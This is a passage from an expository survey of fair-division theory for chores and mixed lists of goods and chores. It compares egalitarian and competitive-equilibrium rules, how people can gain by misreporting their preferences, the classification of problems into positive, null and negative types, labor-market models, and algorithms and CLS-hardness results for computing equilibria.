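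For larger groups, Li and colleagues replace the swap by splitting each person's bundle from the rule for goods equally among everyone else. If xᵢₐ is the amount of item a that the rule assigned to person i, then i does (1 − xᵢₐ)/(n − 1) of that chore. Since a larger value in the first step still means a smaller disutility in the second, this conversion preserves truthfulness and envy-freeness.

Li and colleagues use this method to obtain envy-free rules for any number of people. Under these rules, every lie makes the liar strictly worse off. The rules aren't efficient. With three people, for instance, nobody can do more than half of any chore, even if each has a chore that suits only them.

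Li and colleagues prove that for two people, when each person's disutilities add up to 1, no truthful rule can keep total disutility within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible total. Equal division, for example, is truthful because it ignores reports. If Ruth's disutilities for two chores are (0.01, 0.99) and Tom's are (0.99, 0.01), equal division produces a total of 1, compared with 0.02 if each does the chore they barely mind.

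Truthfulness is easier to achieve if people can report only whether each chore is easy or hard, with the same two disutility values for everyone. For this case, Li and colleagues construct a lottery over whole chores that is truthful, efficient and envy-free when people judge it before the draw. After the draw, the resulting allocation is envy-free up to one chore.

### The egalitarian rule

Under any division, each person bears some fraction of the disutility they would have from doing all the chores. The egalitarian rule, which goes back to Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler in 1978, makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible. This minimum, θ, can be computed quickly with a linear program.

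Everyone then bears exactly this fraction. If Tom bore less, he could take a little work from each of the others, and θ could be lower. The division is efficient for the same reason. With goods, equal fractions can conflict with efficiency. If one person wants only a and two others want only b, efficiency requires giving the first person all of a, but the other two can't both have more than half of b. The rule for goods therefore raises the lowest fraction as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

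For chores, let Ruth's disutilities be (10, 6) and Tom's (5, 1). In an efficient division that treats them fairly, Ruth does a fraction x of a, and Tom does the rest of a and all of b. The whole pile has a disutility of 16 for her and 6 for him, so the egalitarian rule requires

10x/16 = (6 − 5x)/6

The solution is x = 24/35. The competitive rule requires equal ratios for the shared chore, 10/(10x) = 5/(6 − 5x), which gives x = 3/5.

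| Division | Ruth's part of a | Disutilities (Ruth, Tom) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1/2, and 1/2 of b | (8, 3) |
| Competitive | 3/5 | (6, 3) |
| Egalitarian | 24/35 | (48/7, 18/7), or about (6.86, 2.57) |

The competitive rule gives Ruth the whole gain over an equal split. Under the egalitarian rule, both gain, and each bears 3/7 of the disutility they would bear from doing the whole pile alone.

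### How to cheat under each rule

Under the egalitarian rule, people can easily see which way to lie. They gain by overstating how much they dislike the chores they do and understating how much they dislike those they avoid, so that they appear to bear a larger fraction of their total disutility. Bogomolnaia and colleagues compare this to the bargaining tactic of exaggerating one's own concession while playing down the other side's.

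Ruth does none of b, so she could report (10, 3) instead of (10, 6). The egalitarian rule would then assign her about 62 percent of a instead of 69 percent, and her true disutility would fall from 6.86 to 6.24. Under the competitive rule, the same lie would change nothing, because she would receive none of b under either report.

The authors prove that such lies always pay if they leave the reports for shared chores unchanged and don't alter who does some of which chore:

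1. Judged by Ruth's false numbers, the old division gives her a larger fraction than it gives the others.
2. The new common fraction must be smaller than this apparent fraction. Otherwise, nobody would be better off than in the old division and the others would be worse off, so the new division would be inefficient.
3. By her false numbers, Ruth is therefore better off than before.
4. Her false numbers misstate her disutility by the same amount in both divisions, because she lied only about chores that she does in full or not at all. So she is truly better off too.

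As Ruth's reported disutility for b falls towards 2, her true disutility approaches 6, the competitive outcome. But if she goes too far and reports (10, 1), the rule gives her all of b and part of a, and her true disutility rises to about 10.3.

Under the competitive rule, a lie can matter only if it is about a chore that the person does or would do after lying. Tom does all of b and two fifths of a. By reporting (2, 1) instead of (5, 1), he can reduce his share of a to a quarter and his disutility from 3 to 2.25. But if he reports (1.5, 1), he appears to mind a less, relative to b, than Ruth does. The rule then gives him four fifths of a, and his disutility rises to 4.

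With two people, the direction of a profitable misreport is still predictable, since someone who does one chore alone and shares another gains by understating the shared one. In larger groups, the direction can depend on what everyone else reports. Bogomolnaia and colleagues give an example with three people and two goods in which the best report of a true value α is √α, which exaggerates α if it is below 1 and understates it if it is above 1.

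The same calculation for chores gives a different answer. Suppose Omar does part of both chores, while each of the other two people does only one. If his true disutilities are (ρ, 1) and he reports (r, 1), the equilibrium gives him (2r − 1)/(3r) of a and (2 − r)/3 of b. His true disutility is

(2ρ + 2 − ρ/r − r)/3

This is highest at r = √ρ, so that is now the worst report. Omar should move away from it, but how far he can go in each direction depends on the others' tastes. The table shows his true disutility in two groups when his real numbers are (11, 10):

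| Disutilities of the other two | Omar reports (11, 10) | Omar reports (18, 10) | Omar reports (7, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) and (19, 10) | 7 | 5.96 | 7.33 |
| (6, 10) and (12, 10) | 7 | 7.33 | 6.43 |

Each group has only one equilibrium for each report. The lie that helps Omar in one group hurts him in the other, so he needs to know a good deal about the other people in his group before he can lie safely.

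### Whose dislikes should count?

The egalitarian rule can also cause envy, but only among three or more people, because fair share rules out envy between two. Suppose the disutilities for chores a and b are (1, 9) for Ruth, (1, 4) for Mira and (14, 1) for Tom. Tom does all of b, Ruth does two thirds of a, and Mira does the other third, so each bears a fifteenth of the disutility they would bear from doing both chores alone. Ruth envies Mira, who does half as much of a and none of b.

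Ruth envies Mira, who does half as much of chore a. Ruth has to do more only because she dislikes chore b more strongly, although neither does any of b. In one competitive equilibrium, with wages of (2, 1), they each do half of a.

There is another equilibrium, at wages of (0.3, 2.7), in which Ruth does all of a and 7/27 of b. She envies nobody, but her disutility is 10/3, five times what it would be under the egalitarian rule. If the group might end up at this equilibrium, she could reasonably prefer the egalitarian rule, even though it leaves her envious.

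Lost bids have a larger effect in the earlier example of three specialists and one flexible person. There, the egalitarian rule has the flexible person do 1/8 of each chore. If the specialists' disutility for one another's chores rises from 3 to 30, that share falls to 1/62, although no specialist does another's chore in either case.

Under the competitive rule, the flexible person must do at least a quarter of some chore, since doing less than a quarter of every chore would earn less than 1. Bogomolnaia and colleagues make a similar objection to the egalitarian rule for goods, which they think gives the flexible person too much. The opposite view is also defensible, since the flexible person helps the specialists escape work they hate.

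### Choosing between the rules

| | Competitive rule | Egalitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Envy | never | possible with three or more people |
| Outcomes | sometimes exponentially many | always one |
| Small errors in reports | can cause a jump once the group picks one equilibrium | have small effects |
| Inefficient equal split | someone may gain nothing over it | everyone gains |
| Overstating a chore one avoids | leaves that equilibrium in place | can increase one's own work |
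| Computation | no fast exact method known | a linear program |

For goods, the competitive rule is the stronger choice. It matches the egalitarian rule on uniqueness, continuity and computation, and unlike that rule it is both envy-free and resource monotonic. For chores, the competitive rule has only envy-freeness among these properties.

In 2017, Bogomolnaia and colleagues concluded that the egalitarian rule was the more practical choice for chores, but they later decided that neither rule dominates the other. The later view seems right, but the competitive rule's advantage on incentives is smaller than it first appears, because independence of lost bids protects each equilibrium but doesn't protect the choice among equilibria, which a group has to make before anyone can start work.

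A website that must give each of thousands of groups a single answer has good reason to use the egalitarian rule. The competitive rule suits a small group better if its members can see one another's work, would resent an unequal share of the same chore, and can agree on an equilibrium. If the list also includes things that some people want, the egalitarian rule's equal-fractions requirement can conflict with efficiency, which may rule it out.

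## Dividing goods and chores together

Many lists mix things people want with things they don't. Partners who dissolve a business divide its debts as well as its assets, and an inheritance may include a heavily mortgaged house. A manager may add something pleasant to a list of unpopular tasks to make the list more acceptable. People can also disagree about the same item, as when some teachers enjoy a course that others loathe. Bogomolnaia and colleagues extended the competitive rule to mixed lists and found that it treats each list like either a problem of goods or a problem of chores.

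### Prices and budgets of either sign

An item is a good if at least one person likes it and a chore if everyone dislikes it. Goods have positive prices, because anyone who liked a free good would want an unlimited amount. Chores have negative prices, which are wages written with a minus sign. If nobody likes an item but somebody doesn't mind it, its price is zero.

Everyone has the same budget, which is +1, 0 or −1. People choose the best bundle whose total price is at most the budget, and the cheapest one if several are equally good. With a budget of +1, they start with money and can earn more by doing chores. With a budget of 0, they have to pay for any goods by doing chores. With a budget of −1, they have to earn at least 1 more than they spend.

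Suppose Ruth's utilities for items a and b are (4, −2) and Tom's are (1, −5). In equilibrium, each has a budget of +1, the price of a is 4 and the wage for b is 2. Ruth does all of b, which gives her 3 to spend, and buys three quarters of a. Tom does no work and buys the other quarter. Ruth's utility is 1 and Tom's is 1/4.

Competitive divisions of mixed lists are still efficient and envy-free, and they respect fair share. But fair share can be a weak guarantee here. Half of each item would give Tom a utility of −2, while his budget lets him take nothing, for a utility of zero.

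### Three types of problem

A group can't choose the sign of the budget, because the possible utilities determine it. Call people attracted if they like at least one item and repulsed if they like none. Every problem then has one of three types:

| Type | Which utilities are possible | Budget | Competitive outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | all attracted people above zero, all repulsed people at zero | +1 | the largest product of the attracted people's utilities, with nobody below zero |
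| Null | nobody below zero, but only if everyone is at exactly zero | 0 | everyone at zero |
| Negative | somebody is below zero in every division | −1 | every efficient critical point of the product of disutilities, with everyone below zero |

In a positive problem, each person's utility is the same in every equilibrium, as with goods, but a negative problem can have many equilibria with different utilities, as with chores.

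Every problem belongs to one of these three types. Suppose a division leaves nobody with utility below zero and at least one person above it. If an attracted person is at zero and holds something they dislike, someone above zero can take over a little of it. If they hold nothing they dislike, someone else can give them a little of an item they like. Repeating this raises every attracted person above zero, so the problem is positive.

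### Everyone gains or everyone loses

The theorem implies that a competitive division never leaves one person better off and another worse off than if there had been nothing to divide. With a budget of 0 or +1, everyone can afford to take nothing, which gives a utility of zero, so nobody ends up with negative utility. With a budget of −1, everyone ends up with negative utility. If Ruth's bundle gave her a utility of zero or more, two copies of it would be at least as good for her and would cost less, so she would not have chosen just one.

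The same reasoning shows why the type determines the budget. In a positive problem, a budget of −1 would leave everyone's utility below zero, which contradicts efficiency because another division is better for everyone. A budget of 0 also fails, because people could afford to double any bundle they chose, so nobody's utility could be above zero.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues call this property solidarity. Their theorem on lost bids extends to mixed lists if solidarity is added as a condition, but they don't know whether the condition is necessary.

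Independence of lost bids also simplifies mixed problems. If any teacher likes a course, an efficient division gives it only to teachers who like it. The competitive rule then gives the same result whether the other teachers hate the course or don't care about it.

Solidarity can disadvantage someone who values a good that others barely want. If Ruth's utilities change to (4, −5) and Tom's stay at (1, −5), the problem becomes negative. Ruth gets all of a but also has to do nine tenths of b, and both end up with a utility of −1/2. Ruth therefore gets only her fair share, while Tom does better than his, which is −2.

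### An item that turns from a good into a chore

Bogomolnaia and colleagues illustrate the three types with two chores, a and b, and a third item, c, that is worth λ to both people. Ruth's utilities are (−1, −3, λ) and Tom's are (−2, −1, λ). As λ falls from 4 to −3, c turns from a good into a chore:

| λ | Type | Number of equilibria | Utilities (Ruth, Tom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | positive | 1 | (1, 1) |
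| 3 | positive | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 2 | null | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | negative | 1 | (−1/2, −1/2) |
| 0 | negative | 3 | (−3/4, −3/2), (−1, −1), (−2, −2/3) |
| −1 | negative | 4 | (−1, −2), (−3/2, −3/2), (−2, −1), (−5/2, −5/6) |
| −2 | negative | 2 | (−2, −2), (−3, −1) |
| −3 | negative | 1 | (−5/2, −5/2) |

Every row has an equilibrium in which Ruth does a, Tom does b and each takes half of c, which gives each of them a utility of λ/2 − 1. The type changes at λ = 2, where half of c exactly makes up for one chore. At λ = 1, c is still a good, but it is worth too little to make up for both chores.

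As λ falls, the problem becomes negative before it has several equilibria. Working through the values between the whole numbers gives five equilibria whenever λ is between −1 and 1/2, except at 0. Adding an item of small positive value can therefore make it harder to settle on a division. Ruth and Tom have three equilibria without c, but five if c is worth 0.1 to each of them. Only one equilibrium remains if c is worth more than 2/3.

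The extra equilibria arise because, in a negative problem, a good goes to whoever has the highest ratio of its value to their total disutility. This favors people who are already better off, the reverse of what happens in a positive problem. At λ = 0.1, for example, one equilibrium gives all of c to Tom, with utilities (−1, −0.9), and another gives it all to Ruth, with utilities (−0.9, −1).

### When egalitarian rules fail

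For chores alone, the egalitarian rule satisfies egalitarian equivalence, a more general test that Pazner and Schmeidler proposed. The test requires everyone to be indifferent between their own bundle and a common reference bundle, which for the egalitarian rule contains the same fraction of every chore.

With mixed items, even this looser test can conflict with efficiency, as a two-item example from Bogomolnaia and colleagues shows. Ruth's utilities for items a and b are (1, −2), and Tom's are (−2, 1). In the only efficient division, Ruth gets a and Tom gets b, so their utilities add up to 2. Any reference bundle with amounts yₐ and y_b is worth yₐ − 2y_b to Ruth and −2yₐ + y_b to Tom, which add up to −(yₐ + y_b). This sum is never above zero, so it cannot equal 2, and the efficient division fails the test. Under the competitive rule, both items cost 1 and each person buys the one they like,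 which gives the efficient division.

Another egalitarian rule avoids this conflict but gives up solidarity. It moves everyone the same fraction of the way from the utility of their fair share to their highest possible utility. Bogomolnaia and colleagues apply it to the example in which Ruth's utilities are (4, −2) and Tom's are (1, −5). Ruth gets all of a and does six sevenths of b, for a utility of 16/7. Tom does the rest of b and gets none of a, so his utility is −5/7. He would be better off with nothing to divide, although the competitive division benefits them both.

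A group that prefers an egalitarian rule can have efficiency and solidarity if it first checks the problem's type. In a positive problem, each attracted person gets the same fraction of their highest possible utility. In a negative problem, everyone bears the same fraction of their worst possible utility. This rule gives the same utilities as the competitive rule when Ruth's utilities are (4, −2) and when they are (4, −5), though the two rules differ in general. The failure of egalitarian equivalence is therefore not a reason to reject every egalitarian rule, but this one still depends on lost bids.

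### Finding the type and the equilibria

*Competitive Equilibria with a Constant Number of Chores* (Garg, McGlaughlin and colleagues, 2023) shows that a single linear program identifies the type of a problem. The program divides all the items among the attracted people to maximize the lowest utility among them. The problem is positive, null or negative when that utility is above, equal to or below zero, respectively. In the example with item c, this utility is λ/2 − 1 as long as c is a good.

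With additive utilities, a positive problem is easy to solve because it only requires maximizing a product of utilities. Every problem with only chores is negative, so the hardness results that Liu et al. and Kroer et al. proved in November 2026 also apply to negative problems.

Garg and colleagues give fast methods for cases where some part of the problem is small. If the number of items is fixed, each list of prices is a point in a space with one dimension per item. For each person and each pair of items, a flat surface separates prices at which the person prefers one item from prices at which they prefer the other. These surfaces, along with similar ones for the budgets, divide the space into cells, and each cell determines which items each person would choose. A linear program then checks whether the cell contains an equilibrium. Since k surfaces in d dimensions create at most on the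 order of kᵈ cells, the method stays fast when d, the number of items, is fixed.

A similar method works for a fixed number of people. Both methods find every set of equilibrium utilities, so the group could choose, for example, the one that is best for the worst-off person. They also work when extra units of a good become less valuable, in steps, and extra units of a chore become more unpleasant.

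In a negative problem, an equilibrium can be found quickly if the number of chores is fixed, however many people and goods there are. Everyone has to do some chore, so the chores' wages determine how much disutility each person incurs per unit of money, and therefore how much they would pay for each good. This method requires the disutility of a chore to rise at a constant rate, but the value of additional units of a good can fall in steps. For positive problems with such goods, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even without chores, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method.

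For larger lists, Chaudhury and colleagues provide an algorithm that works much like the simplex method for linear programs. It follows the same paths they used to show that the number of equilibria is usually odd. The algorithm is not guaranteed to be fast in general, but their tests on random problems suggest that it will be fast in practice.

### A labor market

A mixed list has one group of people and a fixed amount of each item. In *Competitive Equilibrium in Labor Economies*, Chaudhury and colleagues instead treat every task as a good for the users who pay for it and a chore for the workers who do it. Users have fixed budgets, as in a market for goods, and workers have fixed earning requirements, as in a market for chores. Total budgets must equal total earning requirements. In equilibrium, the amount of each task that users buy equals the amount that workers perform.

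The model suits freelance platforms and laborers who divide their time among several charities after a disaster. It assumes that workers stop once they reach an earnings target, and the paper cites research on gig workers to support this.

If users' utilities are concave and workers' disutilities are convex, then under mild further conditions an equilibrium exists and both welfare theorems hold. If all users have the same budget and all workers have the same requirement, envy-freeness and the fair-share guarantee hold within each group.

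With linear preferences, users' demand removes the difficulties that arise in a market with chores alone. Suppose Ruth and Tom are workers who must each earn 1, and their disutilities for tasks a and b are (1, 2) and (2, 1). One user has a budget of 2 and values both tasks equally. Wages of 4/3 for a and 2/3 for b were an equilibrium when the amount of work was fixed, but now the user would buy only b, while Ruth would do only a. The market clears only when both tasks have the same price.

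More generally, any mixture of two lists of equilibrium prices is also a list of equilibrium prices, so these lists can't form separate clusters. Raising the price of a task in short supply also works better than it does with chores alone. With chores alone, the amount of work is fixed, so a higher wage raises the total pay on offer for a chore. That total may rise by more than workers' earnings from the chore, which widens the gap between the two. In the labor market, a higher price leaves users spending no more on the task than before and workers earning no less from it. An algorithm based on this finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time.

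They also show that the equilibrium prices solve a linear program. Let vᵢₐ be the value of task a to user i, who has a budget of Bᵢ, and let cⱼₐ be its disutility to worker j, who must earn Eⱼ. The program is:

maximize Σᵢ Bᵢ log βᵢ − Σⱼ Eⱼ log αⱼ

subject to log vᵢₐ + log βᵢ ≤ log pₐ ≤ log cⱼₐ + log αⱼ

Here, βᵢ is the lowest price at which user i can buy a unit of utility, and αⱼ is the highest pay that worker j can get per unit of disutility. The program is linear in the logarithms of the prices and of these two quantities. Whether the equilibria of a market for goods alone have such a program is an open question.

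The equilibrium conditions don't determine the general level of prices. If every price doubles, users buy half as much and workers do half as much for the same pay, and the market still clears. Workers prefer the higher prices and users the lower ones, so they have to agree on how much work the budgets should buy. Flatmates have to get all their chores done, so the model can't replace the competitive rule for them.

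## Finding an equilibrium: algorithms and computational hardness

Equilibria are harder to compute when the amount of work is fixed than in the labor market. An exact method finds every equilibrium in small problems. Approximate methods have worked well in tests on large problems, but two papers from November 2026 show that there is probably no fast method for finding exact equilibria if people can have unequal duties.

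### Listing every equilibrium in a small problem

An equilibrium is easy to work out once we know who does some of which chore. The method of Brânzei and Sandomirskiy therefore tries every plausible graph of who does what, in three phases:

1. **List the graphs.** Compare people in pairs, as in the upper bound on the number of equilibria. Each pair has at most 2m + 1 patterns of who can do which chore. Choose a pattern for every pair, and link a person to a chore only if all of that person's patterns allow it.
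2. **Compute one candidate for each graph.** As in the proof that the number of equilibria is finite, shared chores fix the proportions between people's disutilities, and earnings fix the scale.
3. **Test the candidate.** This takes a maximum-flow calculation, which finds how much can pass through a network of pipes with limited capacities.

The test treats pay as a flow through a network. Given candidate disutilities Uᵢ, each chore's wage is the lowest ratio uᵢₐ/Uᵢ across people. A pipe with capacity 1 leads from the source to each person. Pipes also lead from each person to the chores for which that person has the lowest ratio, and from each chore to the drain, with the chore's wage as the capacity. The candidate is an equilibrium exactly when the wages add up to n and a flow of n can reach the drain, because everyone then earns 1 and all the work gets done. Dividing a person's pay from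 a chore by the chore's wage gives the share of the chore they do.

In the running example, take the graph in which Ruth does only b while Tom does a and some of b. The second phase gives disutilities of 3 for Ruth and 3/2 for Tom. Ruth's ratio for a is then 1/3, which is lower than Tom's 4/3. The wages are therefore 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b. They add up to 1 instead of 2, so the candidate fails.

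For a fixed number of people n, the method takes on the order of m^(n(n−1)/2 + 3) arithmetic operations to divide m chores. That is m⁶ for three people, m¹³ for five and m⁴⁸ for ten. Doubling the number of chores multiplies the bound by 64 for three people and by 8,192 for five.

If the number of chores is fixed instead, chores and people swap roles, and the bound is n^(m(m−1)/2 + 3). They can swap because each person picks the chores with the lowest uᵢₐ/pₐ, which is disutility with a weight of 1/pₐ on each chore instead of a weight on each person.

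With three people and five chores, comparing pairs leaves at most 11³ = 1,331 graphs out of 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy consider it reasonable to try all 32,768 for problems of this size, since that is easier to program.

With many people and many chores, no method can list every equilibrium quickly, because there can be exponentially many. Finding one could still be easier.

### Searching over wages

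For goods, an optimization method can maximize the Nash product. A similar approach fails for chores, where the method would reduce the logarithm of the product of disutilities until it reached a critical point. *Competitive Equilibrium for Chores* (Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) explains that this logarithm tends to minus infinity as anyone's disutility approaches zero, so from almost every starting point, standard methods move toward a division in which somebody does nothing. The paper calls these divisions poles.

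They avoid the problem by searching over wages instead of divisions. At wages p, let

αᵢ = maxₐ (pₐ/uᵢₐ)

be the most that person i can earn per unit of disutility. The least disutility with which i can earn 1 is then 1/αᵢ. Now define

Ψ(p) = −Σᵢ log αᵢ = −Σᵢ log maxₐ (pₐ/uᵢₐ)

for all positive wages that add up to n. This is the logarithm of the Nash product that would result if everyone chose their best work at these wages, whether or not the choices matched the work available. If people have different earning requirements, each person's term is multiplied by Bᵢ.

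Liu and colleagues state that wages are equilibrium wages exactly when no small change that keeps their total fixed would raise Ψ to first order. To see why, suppose each person has a single best chore. A small increase in the wage of chore a then lowers Ψ at a rate equal to the amount of a that people want to do. Shifting a little pay from a to b therefore raises Ψ if people want to do more of a than of b. If they want to do exactly one unit of each, the shift has no first-order effect. When someone is indifferent between chores, the rate at which Ψ changes depends on the direction of the wage change, and the condition must hold in every direction.

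The requirement that wages add up to n is essential. The program that Chaudhury and colleagues first derived, by analogy with the one for goods, maximizes Σₐ pₐ − Σᵢ log αᵢ without fixing the total. It has its own poles, because its objective grows without limit as all the wages shrink to zero. Fixing the total removes them, because at least one wage must then be n/m or more, so no αᵢ can approach zero. Every equilibrium already satisfies the requirement, so none are lost, and Chaudhury and colleagues prove that the requirement doesn't introduce false ones.

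In the running example, all possible wages have the form (1 + t, 1 − t), so we can follow Ψ along a line:

- **For t between −1/3 and 1/3**, Ruth's best chore is a and Tom's is b. Then Ψ = −log(1 + t) − log(1 − t) = −log(1 − t²), which is lowest at t = 0 and rises in both directions.
- **For t above 1/3**, both prefer a. Then Ψ = log 2 − 2 log(1 + t), which falls as t grows.
- **For t below −1/3**, both prefer b, and Ψ falls as t moves further from zero.

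So Ψ has a local minimum at t = 0 and maxima at t = 1/3 and t = −1/3. These points correspond to the three equilibria, with wages (1, 1), (4/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 4/3). Ψ is 0 at the first and log(9/8) at the other two, the logarithms of the Nash products found earlier.

### A greedy method

Because the search over wages has no poles, a simple uphill method works. Chaudhury and colleagues use a greedy version of the Frank–Wolfe method, which replaces a curved objective with its tangent and jumps to the best point for the tangent. If ᾱᵢ is person i's current value of αᵢ, each step solves this linear program:

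minimize Σᵢ αᵢ/ᾱᵢ over wages p and values αᵢ

subject to pₐ ≤ αᵢuᵢₐ for every person i and chore a, and Σₐ pₐ = n

At the current wages the sum is n, so the minimum is n or less. Since the curve −log αᵢ lies above its tangent, the new wages can't give a lower Ψ than the old ones.

Suppose the method starts from wages of (1.1, 0.9) in the running example. Ruth's ᾱ is 1.1 and Tom's is 0.9, so reducing Tom's counts for more. Lowering the wage of b reduces Tom's ᾱ until a pays twice as much as b, when Tom becomes indifferent between the two chores. The first step therefore moves the wages to (4/3, 2/3). The second step leaves them unchanged and produces the matching division.

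By linear programming duality, the linear program also finds how many copies of the whole pile of chores the group could do if each person's disutility were capped at 1/ᾱᵢ. This resembles the egalitarian rule, except that the caps change from step to step. At an equilibrium, the answer is exactly one copy. Scaling any step's solution to one copy gives a complete division in which everyone does only the chores that pay them most per unit of disutility, so the division is efficient. Until the method converges, this division falls short of an equilibrium only in people's earnings.

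The starting wages can determine which equilibrium the method finds without anyone noticing. The method moves uphill on Ψ, and the equal outcome in the running example is a local minimum, so starting from any other wages leads to one of the lopsided equilibria. A group that used the method would get an efficient and envy-free division, but either Ruth or Tom would get the whole benefit, depending on the starting wages.

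### What "approximate" means

The guarantees for large problems concern approximate equilibria. For a small number ε, an ε-approximate equilibrium relaxes the definition in three ways:

- Each person earns between 1 − ε and 1/(1 − ε) times their requirement.
- Each person's disutility is at most 1/(1 − ε) times the least with which they could earn the same pay.
- People do between 1 − ε and 1/(1 − ε) units of each chore.

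With ε = 0.01, earnings can be off by about 1 percent, and up to 1 percent of a chore may remain undone.

Chaudhury and colleagues also define a stronger version that relaxes only the first condition. It is an exact equilibrium for slightly unequal earning requirements, so it is fully efficient. With additive disutilities, nobody's disutility is more than 1/(1 − ε)² times what another person's bundle would give them. For ε = 0.01, this limits envy to about 2 percent.

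Two earlier approximation methods date from 2022. Shant Boodaghians, Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury and Ruta Mehta devised an exterior-point method, which avoids the poles by approaching the possible disutility profiles from outside. *Competitive Equilibrium with Chores* introduced a combinatorial algorithm, which works with flows of money between people and chores. The table gives upper bounds on the number of steps, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors:

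| Method | Steps | Work in each step |
|---|---|---|
| Exterior point | n³/ε² | a nonlinear convex program |
| Combinatorial | nm/ε² | a nonlinear convex program |
| Greedy | n/ε² | one linear program |

For 100 people and 100 chores, the greedy method's bound is a hundredth of the combinatorial algorithm's and a ten-thousandth of the exterior-point method's. Each of its steps also takes less computation.

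Chaudhury and colleagues compared the greedy and exterior-point methods on problems with five kinds of random disutilities and on data derived from reviewers' bids for conference papers. The problems had up to several hundred people and 1,000 chores. The greedy method solved all of them, usually in 10 to 30 steps. With more than 300 people and chores, it found an exact equilibrium within a minute. The exterior-point method was usually competitive when it worked, but it often failed, and for some kinds of disutilities it failed on every problem with a few hundred people and a few hundred chores.

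### Adjusting wages step by step

A group could also imitate a market by raising the wages of chores that attract too little work and lowering the others. Economists call this process tâtonnement. It amounts to increasing Ψ in small steps, since Ψ rises when pay shifts away from chores that people want to do too much of.

In the running example, at wages of (1.1, 0.9), Ruth needs to do only 0.91 units of chore a to earn 1, while Tom has to do 1.11 units of chore b. Too little of a gets done, so its wage goes up. Ruth then does even less of it, and its wage goes up again. This continues until a pays twice as much as b and Tom becomes willing to help with a. The usual response to a shortage, a higher wage, therefore moves the group away from the equal outcome.

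With additive disutilities, people switch chores abruptly as wages change. The process is easier to analyze if each person's disutility has the form

Dᵢ = (Σₐ cᵢₐ xₐ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ greater than 1

where xₐ is the amount of chore a that the person does and cᵢₐ is a positive rate. Economists call this constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. The flatmates who tire as they work, with disutility √(x² + y²), are the case ρ = 2. People with such tastes do some of every chore and adjust the amounts smoothly.

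Kroer and colleagues cite two 2026 papers that prove convergence to an approximate equilibrium for CES disutilities. *Tâtonnement Dynamics for Fisher Markets with Chores* analyzes one version of the process, and *Fully Distributed Tâtonnement for Chores Markets* develops another that updates wages by multiplying them. For additive disutilities, a 2024 method by He Chen, Chonghe Jiang and Anthony Man-Cho So converges to an exact equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. But the rate depends on a constant that varies by problem and may be arbitrarily large.

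### The class CLS

The step bounds for approximate equilibria grow with 1/ε², so every extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies them by 100. This is fine for a group that accepts an error of 1 percent, but it rules out using the bounds to reach an exact equilibrium, which may require exponentially small errors. Kroer and colleagues show that if the reported numbers are fractions, equilibrium wages are too, and their length is at most polynomial in the length of the input, so an exact answer is short enough to write down. Until November 2026, it was unknown whether anyone could find these wages in polynomial time.

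NP-hardness, which applied to deciding whether an equilibrium exists when some people can't do some chores, is a poor fit here because an equilibrium always exists when everyone can do everything. For problems like this, computer scientists use classes based on why a solution must exist:

- **PPAD** contains problems where a solution lies at the far end of a path from a known starting point. The path may be exponentially long.
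- **PLS** contains problems where a solution is a point at which no local change improves some score. Reaching one may take exponentially many improvements.
- **CLS**, which stands for continuous local search, contains the problems that belong to both. John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani proved this description. A typical member is the problem of finding a point where gradient descent on a smooth function comes to rest.

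The simplex-like algorithm for mixed lists follows a path to an equilibrium, which puts the problem of finding an exact equilibrium for chores in PPAD. The combinatorial algorithm in *Competitive Equilibrium with Chores* is a local search, which puts the problem in PLS as well. The problem is therefore in CLS.

A problem is CLS-complete if it belongs to CLS and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. Another CLS-complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, to a given precision, in a congestion game, such as one where drivers choose routes that slow down as more people use them. Liu and colleagues note that several standard assumptions in cryptography imply that CLS-complete problems have no fast algorithm. CLS-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, but still strong.

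### From quadratic programs to chores

Liu et al. and Kroer et al. independently proved that finding an exact equilibrium for additive disutilities is CLS-complete. Both proofs start from a problem that Fearnley et al. had shown to be CLS-complete. The task is to find a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of a quadratic function of several variables, each between 0 and 1.

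The running example is almost a quadratic program of this kind with one variable. Between t = −1/3 and t = 1/3, Ψ is −log(1 − t²), which is close to t². The first-order points for maximizing t² on this interval are its two ends and its middle, and these are the three equilibria. The problem is easy with one variable, but nobody knows a fast general method for many interacting variables. Each proof turns such a quadratic program into a chore problem whose equilibrium wages give a first-order point.

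Liu and colleagues make Ψ behave like the quadratic function. They give each variable xⱼ its own chore, which pays 1 + hxⱼ relative to a reference chore, where h is a tiny number. They also add a person for whom this chore pays the most per unit of disutility. That person contributes −log(1 + hxⱼ) to Ψ, which is roughly −hxⱼ + h²xⱼ²/2. Scaling the wages to the required total cancels the linear terms and leaves a sum of squared differences (xⱼ − xₖ)².

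To match a given quadratic function, the authors need to subtract some of these squares. No single person can contribute a negative square, so they build it from absolute values, using the identity

−a²/2 = −b|a| − (|a| − b)²/2 + b²/2

The first term on the right is an absolute value, the last is a constant, and the middle one is a new negative square, so the identity can be applied to it again. If a lies between −1 and 1 and b is 1/2, then |a| − b lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Each repetition halves the range, so after ten repetitions the number still to be squared is below 0.001 in absolute value.

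Each repetition adds three people and two chores. One person has a disutility per unit of q for each of two existing chores and 1 for a new chore. The new chore doesn't pay enough for this person to earn the required amount, so they must also do one of the old ones. They will do both only if the new chore pays 1/q times the higher of the two old wages. The logarithm of that higher wage contains the absolute value that the proof needs. The other two people make the second new chore pay q times the lower old wage. The two new wages are the input for the next repetition. Even a quadratic program with two variables becomes a chore division problem with at least 75 people and 51 chores.

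**Kroer and colleagues encode the first-order conditions directly in wages and pay.** They first rewrite the quadratic program so that its only limits are on differences between variables:

minimize −½ Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ² subject to zⱼ − zᵢ ≤ Cᵢⱼ and Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ = 0

This step requires approximating squares with the cost of sending a flow through a network. The network is small because doubling the number of straight pieces in the cost curve adds only two nodes. A network with 42 nodes gives a curve with more than a million pieces.

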